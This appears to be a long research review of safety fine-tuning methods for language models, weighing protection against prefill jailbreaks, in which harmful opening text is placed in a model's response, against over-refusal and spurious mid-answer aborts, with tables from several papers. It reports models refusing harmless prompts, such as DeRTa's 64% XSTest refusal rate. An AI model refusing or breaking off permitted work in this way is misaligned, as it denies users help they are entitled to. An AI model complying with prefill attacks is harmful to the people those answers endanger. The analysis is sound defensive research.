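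Many papers report results for only one setting of each method. Suppose method A lets 5% of attacks through and refuses 18% of harmless requests, while method B lets 20% through and refuses 7%. Neither is better on both measures. A weaker setting of A might let 20% through and refuse only 5%, which would make A the better choice at B's level of safety. A stronger setting of B might let 5% through and refuse 14%, which would make B better at A's level. In that case, the two methods' tradeoff curves would cross, and the choice would depend on how much safety the developer needs. The two published results don't show whether this happens. Qi and colleagues varied both the depth and the share of their recovery examples, which makes their results more informative than most.

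A plot of many different models isn't a trade-off curve either, because the models differ in far more than how strictly their developers trained them to refuse. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing safe ones, and concluded that most models gain safety by over-refusing. Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.03 between over-refusal and harmful compliance. The two studies used different models and prompts, and a model can respond safely to a harmful prompt without refusing it, which would weaken the correlation in the second study.

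Changing one thing within a model is more informative. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt that asked for safe and helpful behavior, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and 55 more of the safe ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20 and 10. Relative to the gain in harmful prompts refused, the same system prompt reduced helpfulness much more in GPT-3.5 Turbo than in Mistral Large. However, with only two measurements per model, most of each model's trade-off curve is still unknown.

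### What a combined score hides

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, propose a method called PreSafe, which trains a reasoning model to decide whether to refuse before it starts to reason. To compare it with two earlier methods, SafeChain and R2D, they counted refusals on 500 ordinary requests from Alpaca and 313 harmful ones from a set called StrongREJECT, and combined the counts into an F1 score:

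F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c),

where a is the number of harmful requests that the model refuses, b the number of ordinary requests that it refuses and c the number of harmful requests that it answers. These are their percentages for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The last column recalculates F1 for a population in which one request in 1,000 is harmful.

| Training | Refusals: ordinary requests | Refusals: harmful requests | F1 | F1 at 1 in 1,000 |
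|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 49.4 | 61.0 | 1.2 |
| SafeChain | 1.0 | 47.1 | 63.4 | 8.2 |
| R2D | 37.2 | 94.2 | 74.3 | 0.5 |
| PreSafe | 8.8 | 95.2 | 91.0 | 2.1 |

PreSafe dominates R2D. None of the other three rows dominates another, so a developer who cared mostly about ordinary users might reasonably prefer SafeChain. R2D's F1 score is eleven points higher than SafeChain's, even though R2D makes the model refuse more than a third of ordinary requests. This ranking depends on the mixture of 500 and 313 requests, which nobody chose to resemble real use. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, SafeChain would come first and R2D last.

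Different models can also get nearly the same score. SafeChain scores 63.4 in the table, and R2D scores 62.9 on Qwen3-8B, where the model refused 71.8% of ordinary requests and 98.5% of harmful ones. A model that refused everything would score 55.6, higher than 4 of the 24 results that Chen and colleagues report. One of those four is from an untrained model that refuses only 4% of ordinary requests.

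The score also counts only refusals. If the model answers a harmless request, the answer doesn't affect the score, whether it is excellent or stops halfway without an apology.

Varying the weight on PreSafe's extra training signal could produce a proper trade-off curve between safety and helpfulness. With the weight at zero, a 7-billion-parameter model failed to refuse 53.6% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, compared with 18.8% at the chosen weight. Plotting the curve would require testing several weights and measuring the refusal rate on ordinary requests at each one.

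### How large a difference has to be

A refusal rate p measured on n prompts has a standard error of about

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For a rate of 14% on XSTest's 250 safe prompts, the standard error is √(0.14 × 0.86 / 250) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 18%. The ten types of question aren't a random sample, so the interval is only a guide to how much the rate might change with another 250 questions of the same types.

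Gemma's rate fell from 14.0% before deep alignment to 12.8% afterwards, or from 35 questions to 32. This is a drop of 1.2 points, and the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points if the two versions had answered separate sets of questions. Because both answered the same questions, a more sensitive comparison can use only the questions where they differed. Even in the case that would most favour a real drop, where exactly three answers changed and all in the same direction, chance alone would produce such agreement one time in four.

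Finding no aborted answers in a small test set is weak evidence that a model never aborts. If a model aborts none of n answers, the 95% upper limit on its true abort rate is about 3/n. The limit is 1.2% for 250 answers, and a developer who wanted to exclude a rate of 0.1% would need about 3,000 answers with no aborts.

### A test for spurious aborts

A test for spurious aborts needs prompts whose good answers are long and harmless but dark, such as murder scenes or histories of massacres. The tester would let each answer run until the model stops, at the same temperature that real users get, and record whether it was complete, ended in a refusal, or stopped too early without one. A judge would have to see the whole text, because a narrator's "I can't breathe" could be mistaken for the start of a refusal.

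Finding rare refusals this way requires many long answers. A second measurement, which uses prefills, takes less compute. The tester places a finished, harmless text on a dark subject in the model's response and measures the model's probability of starting a refusal at every position. One pass through the model gives the next-token probabilities for all positions. The word "I" opens many refusals, but it also opens many sentences in the novelist's scene. Wherever a possible opening has a noticeable probability, the tester would therefore have the model continue for a dozen tokens, several times over, and count the actual refusals. This gives an estimate of hₜ, the risk of refusal at each token, and the chance of losing the whole answer is again 1 − Π(1 − hₜ). The estimates would also show whether the risk is concentrated in the poisoning passage or builds up over the whole dinner.

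Because the model didn't write the prefilled text, it may be more or less likely to stop there than in its own writing, so each measurement serves as a check on the other. Both need a matched baseline, which is a model trained on the same data for the same time but without the mid-response refusal training. Both also need a set of harmful prefills of similar length and subject, since a model that never stops would otherwise get a perfect score.

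Zhang and colleagues ran an over-refusal test that comes fairly close to measuring the loss of helpfulness. They interrupted answers to harmless benchmark questions at intervals to check them, and counted an over-refusal if any check flagged the answer. They ran this test on external safety classifiers and on their own method, but not on the model trained to refuse mid-response, for which they compared only ordinary refusal rates. One external classifier, Llama Guard 4, flagged answers to 13.2% of MMLU questions, while their own linear classifier flagged at most 1.8% on any benchmark.

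Those figures show why a test should count whole answers rather than single positions. The linear classifier was right at more than 99.5% of individual positions in harmful and harmless text. If it raised false alarms independently at 0.5% of positions, checking every 25 tokens would stop a third of all harmless 2,000-token answers. The measured rates were far lower, which couldn't have been predicted from accuracy at single positions. The benchmark answers were presumably shorter, and false alarms may be rarer than misses or cluster in a few answers.

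On XSTest, the linear classifier has a rate of 0.4% and the unmodified Gemma model has a rate of 14.0%. These results need to be compared with care, because the classifier can only stop answers and can't make Gemma answer what it already refuses. The 0.4% therefore presumably counts only the classifier's alarms, and a user would also face Gemma's own refusals.

### Rates on a benchmark and aborts in use

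Most people who use a chatbot ask for nothing harmful, and this changes what an abort rate means in practice. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, that the model stops 95% of those, and that it also breaks off 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are harmful and the model stops 95 of them. Of the 99,900 harmless ones, it breaks off 999. The share of aborts that are justified is

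95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%,

so about ten of every eleven users who see the model stop had asked for something harmless. For half of the aborts to be justified, the spurious rate would have to fall to just under 0.1%.

The share of aborts that are justified is even lower if standard refusal training already makes the model refuse most harmful requests at the start. If it refuses 90 of the 100 harmful requests then, only ten reach the middle of an answer, and about 1% of the aborts are justified.

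A low share of justified aborts doesn't prove that the training is a mistake. Röttger and colleagues argue that it can be reasonable to tolerate some needless refusals for a large gain in safety, and preventing one poisoning might justify interrupting many stories. The 1% abort rate for harmless conversations also has to be an average over everything people ask. If the model breaks off 10% of dark but harmless answers and no other harmless ones, and 2% of harmless conversations are dark, the overall rate is 0.2% and about a third of the aborts are justified. The developer would have to measure that 2% in its own traffic, because a benchmark made up entirely of alarming prompts doesn't show how common such prompts are.

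## Recovery examples: helpfulness as their depth and share increase

A developer who trains a model on recovery examples must choose how far into a harmful answer the refusals come and how many such examples to include. Qi and colleagues varied both on Llama-2-7B-Chat and measured attack success and helpfulness at each setting. That model was released in 2023 and is far behind current ones, but the experiment shows how helpfulness changes as refusals come later and recovery examples become more numerous.

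### The loss and the data

The training minimises

L = 0.2 × E[−log P(r | x, h₍≤k₎)] + 0.8 × E[−log P(y | z)],

where E is an average over training examples. In the first term, x is a harmful request, h₍≤k₎ is the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and r is a refusal. Only the tokens of the refusal count towards the loss. The harmful tokens serve as context, so the model isn't trained to write them. In the second term, z is a harmless instruction and y is the answer that the model gave to it before this training.

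In each example, k is zero with probability 1 − p, which gives an ordinary refusal at the start. Otherwise, k is a whole number drawn uniformly at random from 1 to C. So C sets the maximum depth of the recovery examples, and p sets their share of the safety data. The main run used p = 0.5 and C = 100. The harmful text stops at the k-th token, often mid-sentence, and the refusal follows without any transition. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the result isn't coherent language.

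The researchers collected 256 harmful requests, mostly from an earlier set of attempts to provoke a model into harmful answers. Llama 2 wrote the refusals, and a copy they had fine-tuned to undo its safety training wrote the harmful answers. Each training step used 16 of these safety examples and 64 harmless instructions from Alpaca. Over ten passes through the 256 requests, which took 160 steps, the model was trained on 2,560 safety examples, about half of them with a harmful opening, and 10,240 harmless ones.

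### How the utility data protects helpfulness

Using the model's own answers as utility data has a mathematical advantage. If the model samples y from its own distribution, the average gradient at the start of training is zero:

Σ P(y | z) ∇ log P(y | z) = ∇ Σ P(y | z) = ∇ 1 = 0,

where the sums run over all possible answers. The harmless examples therefore don't push the model in any particular direction at first. Once the refusals have changed it, they pull it back towards its original answers. Answers from another model would pull it towards that model's style from the first step. The cancellation is only approximate here, because Qi and colleagues' default sampling settings discard unlikely tokens, which makes the sampled answers more predictable than the model's full distribution.

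The harmless answers also directly train the model not to abort needlessly. A 300-token answer provides 300 training predictions, and in each, the correct choice is to continue or finish the answer. But Alpaca consists mostly of short everyday tasks, so this protection may not extend to the novelist's scene. If Llama 2 needlessly refused an Alpaca instruction before this training, the utility data would include that refusal as the correct answer.

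Qi and colleagues kept the weight on utility data fixed at 0.8, so their experiment doesn't show how much helpfulness that data preserved. Some utility data is clearly necessary, because when Xue and colleagues trained only on refusals, their model refused nearly everything.

### The loss on AlpacaEval

Qi and colleagues tested the model before and after the main run. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and MATH is a set of competition math problems. The ± figures appear to be standard deviations over three runs.

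| Test | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 51.8 ± 0.3 | 49.5 ± 0.4 |
| MMLU | 46.3 ± 0.7 | 46.6 ± 0.5 |
| BBH | 38.3 ± 0.5 | 39.6 ± 0.4 |
| MATH | 3.6 ± 0.2 | 3.2 ± 0.1 |
| GSM8K | 25.5 ± 0.2 | 25.2 ± 0.3 |
| HumanEval | 11.7 ± 0.1 | 11.5 ± 0.2 |

They conclude that the training "does not significantly degrade the model's utility". That is fair for the five tests of correct answers, although some of these could hardly have detected damage. A model that solves only 3.6% of the MATH problems can't score much lower, and the change on HumanEval equals a third of one programming task.

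AlpacaEval is the only one of the six in which a judge compares whole answers for quality. Its score fell by 2.3 points, more than four times the combined spread of the two scores, so repeating the test would probably show a drop again. A different set of 805 instructions might give a noticeably larger or smaller drop.

The score alone doesn't show what caused the drop. A drop of 2.3 points means about 19 fewer wins. If refusals and broken answers caused all of it, and these always lost, there would have to be about 36 of them, or 4.4% of all answers, because the model would have lost nearly half of those comparisons anyway. The same drop could come from slightly duller writing in every answer, which users would barely notice. Shorter answers could also explain part of it, because this version of AlpacaEval didn't correct for length.

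Training on recovery examples evidently didn't make the model harder to adapt to new tasks. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models on three ordinary tasks, and their scores were similar. The model trained on recovery examples scored 52.4 on summarising dialogues, compared with 51.7 for the original. It scored 99.0 on writing database queries, compared with 99.1, and 42.0 on school mathematics, compared with 41.7.

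### Deeper recovery examples

In the first sweep, p stayed at 0.5 while C rose from 5 to 100. The table shows attack success rates for harmful prefills of 40 and 160 tokens. The last two columns show how many AlpacaEval points were lost for every 10-point drop in attack success, compared with the row above.

| Greatest depth C | AlpacaEval | Attack success, 40 tokens (%) | Attack success, 160 tokens (%) | Price, 40 tokens | Price, 160 tokens |
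|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.8 | 57.0 | 47.9 | – | – |
| 5 | 50.9 | 41.8 | 40.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 50.7 | 15.2 | 22.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 50.1 | 8.5 | 14.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

Training to a depth of only five tokens loses 0.9 points of AlpacaEval and still leaves most 40-token attacks working. Increasing the depth to 25 tokens reduces risk much more, for a smaller loss. Going from 50 to 100 tokens lowers helpfulness as much as going from 25 to 50. Against 40-token prefills, this last step reduces attack success less than the step before, but against 160-token prefills it reduces it by 8.1 points, about as much as the step before. How deep a developer should train therefore depends on how long a prefill an attacker is likely to use.

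The model needed few examples at each depth. With C = 5, each depth from one to five tokens came up about 256 times in training. With C = 100, each depth came up only about 13 times, yet attack success stayed below 5% at every prefill length tested up to 80 tokens. The training also protected the model against prefills longer than any it had seen in training. With C = 25, it halved the success rate of 160-token attacks.

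That protection fades eventually. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the Gemma model trained to refuse mid-response refused only about half of the requests after 500 harmful tokens. Deeper training might help, but Qi and colleagues didn't go past 100 tokens. Their last two doublings of depth each lowered helpfulness by 0.6 points. If that continued, reaching 800 tokens would lower it by another 1.8 points, though two doublings are a weak basis for a forecast.

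Each safety figure is a share of 330 requests. The GPT-4 judge counted an attack as successful only if the answer got the highest of five harmfulness scores, so the figures don't count answers that were only somewhat harmful. Qi and colleagues also measured helpfulness and safety under different conditions. They ran AlpacaEval with Llama 2's official system prompt, which stresses safety, but left the system prompt empty for the prefill attacks. A developer would normally use the same system prompt for everyone, so both the helpfulness and the safety in the table may differ from what users would get.

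### A larger share of recovery examples

In the second sweep, C stayed at 100 while p rose from 0.25 to 1. This raised the average number of recovery examples in each batch of 80 from 4 to 16. The number of refusals stayed the same, so each added recovery example replaced an ordinary refusal at the start of a response.

| Share p | AlpacaEval | Attack success, 40 tokens (%) | Attack success, 160 tokens (%) | Price, 40 tokens | Price, 160 tokens |
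|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.8 | 57.0 | 47.9 | – | – |
| 0.25 | 51.2 | 6.4 | 14.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 49.5 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 8.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.75 | 49.0 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| 1.0 | 48.7 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

Returns diminish much faster here. The lowest share reduces the success rate of 40-token attacks by 50.6 points, compared with 54.6 for the highest share, and loses less than a fifth as much on AlpacaEval. Raising p from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the AlpacaEval score by another 1.7 points, or about 14 wins, and stops six more of the 330 attacks at 40 tokens. It also stops about 27 more attacks with 160-token prefills, which might justify the loss if long prefills are a realistic threat. Raising p from 0.75 to 1 stops only two more 40-token attacks.

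Even with p = 1, when no response in the fine-tuning data began with a refusal, none of the plain harmful requests succeeded, evidently because Llama 2's earlier safety training had survived.

Comparing the two tables suggests that a developer should include a few deep examples before adding many shallow ones. The setting with p = 0.25 and C = 100 scores higher on AlpacaEval than all three settings with smaller depths. Fewer 40-token attacks succeed against it than against any of them, and it does at least as well against 160-token attacks. It does slightly worse than C = 25 or C = 50 against five-token prefills, where all three attack success rates are below 3%. Qi and colleagues didn't use this setting for their main results, and they didn't test shares below 0.25, which might have reduced helpfulness even less.

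Most differences between neighbouring settings are too small to trust on their own. If AlpacaEval scores vary between runs by 0.3 or 0.4 points, a difference of 0.2 or 0.6 could easily be noise. Neither sweep has error bars, and retraining the model could add more variation. The trade-off ratios divide one small, uncertain difference by another, so only large contrasts between them mean much.

The overall trend is more reliable than any single step. Helpfulness fell every time C or p rose. The two sweeps cover seven settings, one of which they share. If the settings did not affect AlpacaEval scores, all 5,040 possible orders of the seven scores would be equally likely, and only four would show a fall at every step of both sweeps. Chance alone would produce this pattern about once in 1,260 experiments.

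### The missing baseline

Qi and colleagues compare both sweeps with a "No Augmentation" row, which reports figures for the original Llama 2 without further training. A matched baseline would have used the same 256 requests, utility data and 160 steps, but with p = 0, so that every refusal came at the start. Without that run, we can't directly separate the helpfulness lost to recovery examples from the helpfulness lost to fine-tuning a finished model for longer.

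The share sweep is a partial substitute because it changes only where the refusals come in the response. The AlpacaEval score falls by 2.5 points between p = 0.25 and p = 1. Longer training can't explain this drop, since all four models trained for the same time. A straight line fitted to the four scores gives 51.6 at p = 0, almost the same as the original model's 51.8.

Four noisy scores aren't conclusive, but the source of the data supports the same conclusion. With p = 0, the refusals and harmless answers would all be Llama 2's own responses to the same prompts. By the gradient argument above, training on them should change the model little, except perhaps through memorising the 256 refusals over ten passes. The 2.3-point loss is small, but most of it therefore probably comes from the recovery examples rather than from additional fine-tuning in general.

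### Results on other models

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a comparison closer to the missing one in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, while testing a method of their own. They fine-tuned four chat models with standard refusal training, and again with recovery examples whose harmful openings were 20 to 25 tokens long. Both kinds of training made a single pass over the same 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 alarming but harmless prompts.

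| Model | MT-Bench: original | MT-Bench: standard refusals | MT-Bench: recovery examples | Prefill attack success: original (%) | Prefill attack success: standard refusals (%) | Prefill attack success: recovery examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.89 | 6.27 | 6.28 | 86.8 | 82.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.09 | 4.82 | 4.63 | 30.1 | 64.5 | 0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.55 | 5.33 | 5.40 | 95.8 | 91.0 | 0.6 |
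| Gemma-7B | 5.40 | 4.47 | 4.53 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

Standard refusal training lowered the MT-Bench grade by 0.76 on average and gave little protection against prefills. In Llama 2, it made prefills more successful. Recovery examples gave nearly complete protection and lowered the average grade by another 0.01. On MMLU and GSM8K, the average difference between the two kinds of training was less than a tenth of a point. Individual models' GSM8K scores changed by up to 1.6 points, some up and some down.

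This seems to contradict the share sweep, where late refusals reduced helpfulness and longer training apparently did not. The utility data could explain much of the difference. Xie and colleagues took their ordinary conversations from UltraChat, which was generated with ChatGPT, and don't mention replacing its answers with each model's own. If they used those answers unchanged, both kinds of training would have pulled the models towards another model's answers, which alone could have lowered their grades. Without the matched baseline, a developer might have blamed the recovery examples for the drop.

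The comparison also can't rule out a small loss of helpfulness like the one Qi and colleagues measured. If recovery examples lowered the grades of 4.4% of answers from 6 to 2, the MT-Bench average would fall by about 0.18. That is roughly equal to Llama 2's additional loss, and noise could hide a drop that small in any single model. The harmful openings were also short. The nearest setting in Qi and colleagues' depth sweep, C = 25, reduced helpfulness only about half as much as C = 100.

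These four models, and the slightly newer Gemma-2-9B that Zhang and colleagues tested, all date from 2023 or 2024 and have at most 9 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues report how often Gemma-2-9B refused general benchmark questions, but not how many it answered correctly. The effects could differ in the larger models now in use. Stronger models write longer answers, which leave more room for a spurious abort. They also solve far more mathematics and programming problems than Llama 2 did, so the same benchmarks would show a loss of ability more clearly.

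Qi and colleagues couldn't repeat Meta's alignment training because its data and methods weren't public. They instead added recovery examples to a finished model, an approach they called sub-optimal, which is another reason to treat their result as provisional. A developer could include such examples in the original supervised stage, among a much larger and more varied collection of harmless answers. That might reduce the loss of helpfulness, but it might also weaken the protection.

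### No test of over-refusal

Qi and colleagues did not test helpfulness on harmless prompts that sound harmful. Llama 2 would have been a poor model for such a test, because it already refused most of the hard prompts in OR-Bench, so its refusal rate had little room to rise.

It is unclear how a larger share of recovery examples would affect a less restrictive model. In ordinary refusal training, the effect of adding more refusals depends on their wording. Kim and Kim increased the number of harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B's training from 256 to 1,024. The share of safe XSTest questions that the model answered fell from 48% to 24% when each refusal was only a stock sentence, but from 39% to 36% when an explanation followed the stock sentence. The refusals that Llama 2 wrote for Qi and colleagues are probably closer to the longer kind, since the example they print from that model is 325 tokens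 long. This gives some reason to hope that adding more of them wouldn't greatly increase over-refusal.

But Kim and Kim's refusals all came directly after the request. When a refusal follows a harmful opening, the model could also learn to refuse because of cues in the answer itself, and a longer refusal wouldn't necessarily prevent that. Qi and colleagues could have looked for this by measuring how much training changed the model's predictions in finished, harmless crime scenes, as they did for harmful answers. Xie and colleagues tested over-refusal directly. Compared with standard refusals, recovery examples led to less over-refusal in the two Llama models but more in Mistral and Gemma.

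## Refusal taught at every token of the response

A recovery example shows the model one place in a harmful answer where it should stop. Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa), proposed in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, also trains the model to stop at every other place in the same answer. On mathematics, knowledge questions and everyday instructions, DeRTa models scored about as well as models with standard refusal training. But the one DeRTa model tested on harmless questions that sound harmful refused 64% of them, compared with 18.8% for its baseline.

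### One switch or many

Each item of safety data consists of a harmful request q, a safe response r and a complete harmful answer h. The loss has two terms:

loss = −E[log P(r | q, h₍≤k₎)] − E[Σₜ log P(sorry | q, h₍<t₎)],

where the sum runs over all L tokens of the harmful answer. The first term is the same single-switch loss that recovery examples use, except that k can be anything from zero to L, while Qi and colleagues stopped at 100 tokens. The second term, called Reinforced Transition Optimization (RTO), raises the probability of "sorry" at every position. As with recovery examples, the harmful text serves only as context.

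Suppose a request asks for help with a forgery and the whole harmful answer is "First, trace the signature", which is five tokens counting the comma. RTO trains the model to write "sorry" after the request alone, and then after "First", "First,", "First, trace" and "First, trace the". A recovery example made from the same answer would train the switch to refusal at only one of these points. An answer of L tokens therefore gives L training signals instead of one. One pass through the model covers every position, so the extra signals need almost no additional computing power.

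RTO trains only the first word of the refusal. The model learns how to continue after "sorry" from the first term.

### Why denser training could cause more aborts

A recipe could also begin with "First" or "First,". Refusing after these words is correct in this example because the model's input also includes the harmful request. But RTO trains the model on many refusals that follow innocent words, and the model will wrongly abort harmless responses if it relies on those words more than on the request.

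According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, training a model to give some response to one prompt makes the same response more likely for a related prompt, roughly in proportion to a measure of how similar the two prompts are. If this also holds for half-written answers, then each of the L points in an answer where RTO trains refusal would also make refusal more likely in similar half-written answers.

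A simple calculation shows how much the density of signals could matter. Suppose the model relied entirely on one cue, the phrase "into his glass", and ignored everything else. In the training data, the phrase occurs once in each of 100 harmful answers and once in each of 100 harmless ones, and all the answers are 200 tokens long. If "sorry" is the correct next word a times and an ordinary word is correct b times, the part of the loss that depends on p, the probability of "sorry" after the phrase, is

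−a log p − b log(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = a / (a + b). With RTO, a and b are both 100, so p is 50%. With recovery examples, the switch falls at a random point, and it comes directly after the phrase in only about one harmful answer in 200. On average a is then 0.5, and p is about 0.5%. RTO makes an abort at this phrase a hundred times more likely, and the risk accumulates over every such phrase in a long answer.

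This is a worst case, because a real model can also use the request and the rest of the answer. Diluting the "sorry" signals is impractical, since it would take 19,900 harmless answers containing the phrase to bring p back down to 0.5%. Instead, the model has to learn from the harmless answers in the utility data to use something other than the phrase, such as the fact that the user asked for a scene in a novel. Matching the harmless data to the triggers, as Xue and colleagues did for requests, could make this possible if finished answers were matched too.

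DeRTa's utility data wasn't chosen with this in mind. It consisted of 60,000 examples from Evol-Instruct, a general collection of instructions, used alongside 3,000 harmful requests. If harmful and harmless answers are equally long, the model trains on 20 ordinary next words for every "sorry" in RTO. With one switch to refusal per 300-token answer, the ratio would be 6,000 to one. The researchers also used ChatGPT to filter the Evol-Instruct data for safety, which may have removed some of the dark but harmless examples that would have helped most.

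RTO's signal is a single stock word repeated hundreds of times per answer, which could make things worse. Kim and Kim found that stock refusal sentences encourage a model to rely on surface features.

### Helpfulness by model

The main experiments started from base models without instruction training. The baseline used the same 60,000 harmless examples as DeRTa, plus 6,000 harmful requests with ordinary refusals. It had twice as many harmful requests as DeRTa because the researchers counted each DeRTa item as two pairs, one with the safe response and one with the harmful answer.

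The table gives the baseline's score first and DeRTa's second. The scores are consistent with 500 questions per test. The last column averages the results of the five attacks that the researchers ran on every model.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | AlpacaEval | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.4 / 20.4 | 40.2 / 41.8 | 80.7 / 78.7 | 55.2 / 15.9 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 55.0 / 55.8 | 63.0 / 63.6 | 92.0 / 91.7 | 79.1 / 8.7 |
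| Llama-3-8B | 43.8 / 46.4 | 49.0 / 50.4 | 88.3 / 88.7 | 57.3 / 9.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.6 / 77.6 | 70.2 / 70.4 | 97.0 / 96.3 | 67.5 / 6.3 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 91.6 / 89.0 | 78.4 / 77.6 | 97.8 / 94.3 | 25.8 / 1.5 |

In the first four rows, DeRTa raised GSM8K by 0.1 points on average and MMLU by about one point, and lowered AlpacaEval by 0.65 points. None of the twelve individual differences is clearly larger than chance would produce with 500 questions. The averages are more precise, but the AlpacaEval average is still uncertain by plus or minus almost two points, so these results don't rule out a loss as large as the 2.3 points that Qi and colleagues measured for recovery examples. A model that already wins 97% of its comparisons must be facing a weak opponent, and its answers could become noticeably duller before its win rate fell.

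The last row has no matched baseline. It compares Meta's released chat model before and after DeRTa. The share of AlpacaEval comparisons that the model failed to win rose from 2.2% to 5.7%, too large a change to be due to chance. But DeRTa also fine-tuned the model on Evol-Instruct answers, which may well be worse than the data Meta had used. Standard refusal training on the same data might have raised that share just as much.

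All of these tests used greedy decoding. The researchers varied the sampling settings in a separate test but measured only attack success, so we don't know how often a DeRTa model breaks off a harmless answer with random sampling.

### Over-refusal in the 70-billion-parameter model

The researchers ran XSTest only on Llama-3-70B. With standard refusal training, the model refused 47 of the 250 safe prompts (18.8%). With DeRTa, it refused 160 (64.0%). This rise is too large to be due to chance, and it can't be due to the number of harmful requests in training, since the baseline had more of them. It almost certainly comes from the harmful answers in DeRTa's training data and the refusals attached to them.

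The results don't show where in the replies these refusals began. When the researchers attacked the models, 50% to 55% of refusals by DeRTa and its two partial versions came after the start of the response, compared with 20% for the baseline. If the same held for harmless prompts, about half of the 160 refusals would be spurious aborts. The real number may be much lower, because RTO's first signal trains a refusal at the start of the response, and XSTest's prompts contain the alarming word before the model writes anything.

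The researchers then added 200 XSTest prompts to the training data. The refusal rate fell to 18.0%, while the average success rate of six attacks rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The test was small, which makes this apparently excellent trade-off uncertain. The researchers describe all 200 added prompts as over-sensitive samples, which suggests that they came from XSTest's 250 safe prompts and left 50 for the test. In that case, the model refused 9 of the 50, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 31%.

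The remaining prompts were also very similar to the added ones, since the model would have trained on about 20 others of the same type for every test prompt. The result shows that a few hundred well-chosen examples can undo the damage on questions like these. It is much weaker evidence about the novelist's scene, because XSTest's short answers do little to train the model to continue through a long, dark passage.

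The researchers measured only attack success when they tested the two terms separately, so it is unclear which one caused the over-refusal. Averaged over the six attacks, the success rate was 70.6% for the baseline, 47.3% with harmful openings alone, 14.6% with RTO alone and 8.8% with both. RTO provides most of the protection. It is also the more likely cause of the extra refusals, because it adds by far the most signals, but there is no direct evidence for this.

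The model may not need so many signals. When the researchers updated all the parameters of the two smaller models, they applied a 95% dropout rate to the "sorry" token, which presumably means that training ignored a random 95% of these targets. If so, a 300-token answer would give about 15 signals. They also trained the small models with LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added parameters, and they report no such dropout for it. Average attack success for Llama-3-8B was 9.6% with full-parameter training and dropout, and 12.6% with LoRA. For Mistral-7B, it was 15.9% and 13.7%, respectively.

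This comparison is imperfect because the two training techniques differ in other ways, but it suggests that a developer could discard most of RTO's signals and keep most of the protection. In the calculation above, discarding 95% of the signals would reduce the probability of an abort after "into his glass" from 50% to about 5%. The model that refused 64% of XSTest was trained with LoRA and no dropout, so it received every signal. Nobody has reported how often the models with fewer signals refuse harmless questions.

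### Choosing which tokens to train

Later methods are more selective. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, keep the single switch of a recovery example but give some words of the refusal more weight than others. The weight of the refusal's token rₜ is

βₜ = (P*(rₜ) / P₀(rₜ))^(1/τ),

where P₀ is its probability under the original model and P* its probability under a model that DPO has already trained to prefer refusals. Both probabilities take the preceding text into account. With τ = 5, the value they used, a token that the second model considers 32 times as likely gets a weight of 2. Words such as "cannot", which mark the turn from compliance to refusal, tend to get high weights. The method also has a separate term that makes the harmful answer less likely.

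HellaSwag, the test of general ability in the table, asks a model to pick the most sensible continuation of a short passage.

| Training | HellaSwag: Llama-3-8B (%) | HellaSwag: Gemma-2-2B (%) | XSTest refusals: Llama-3-8B (%) | XSTest refusals: Gemma-2-2B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.7 | 53.6 | 40.9 | 42.2 |
| Recovery examples | 56.4 | 51.3 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| With the extra term, equal weights | 56.5 | 50.4 | 40.7 | 40.7 |
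| With the extra term, chosen weights | 57.3 | 50.7 | 44.0 | 44.0 |

With token weighting, Llama regained 0.8 points on HellaSwag and Gemma regained 0.3. Gemma still did slightly worse than with plain recovery examples, so the benefit isn't consistent.

The weighted models also refused more XSTest prompts. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because they cut the harmful openings at random lengths. Some were too short to contain anything harmful, so the model may have learned to switch to a refusal after harmless text. This problem should affect RTO more, because RTO trains a switch to refusal after every opening, including the shortest.

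However, the XSTest figures are weak evidence for over-refusal. As in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, all the rates match multiples of 1/450, which suggests that they cover the 200 unsafe prompts as well as the 250 safe ones. A model that refused every unsafe prompt and no safe one would score 44.4%, almost exactly what the weighted models scored. Llama's increase from 184 refusals to 198 could therefore consist entirely of correct refusals. Zhao and colleagues' report that over-refusal in Gemma fell as training continued is doubtful for the same reason.

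In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues instead select the 100 tokens at each position in a harmful answer that the base model favours most strongly compared with the safety-trained model. They treat these as places where safety training is unfinished, and add a penalty proportional to the square of each token's raw score, which pulls the scores towards zero. The penalty doesn't use any refusal words. To preserve general ability, they also train the model to match a blend of the safety-trained and base models on GSM8K's training problems.

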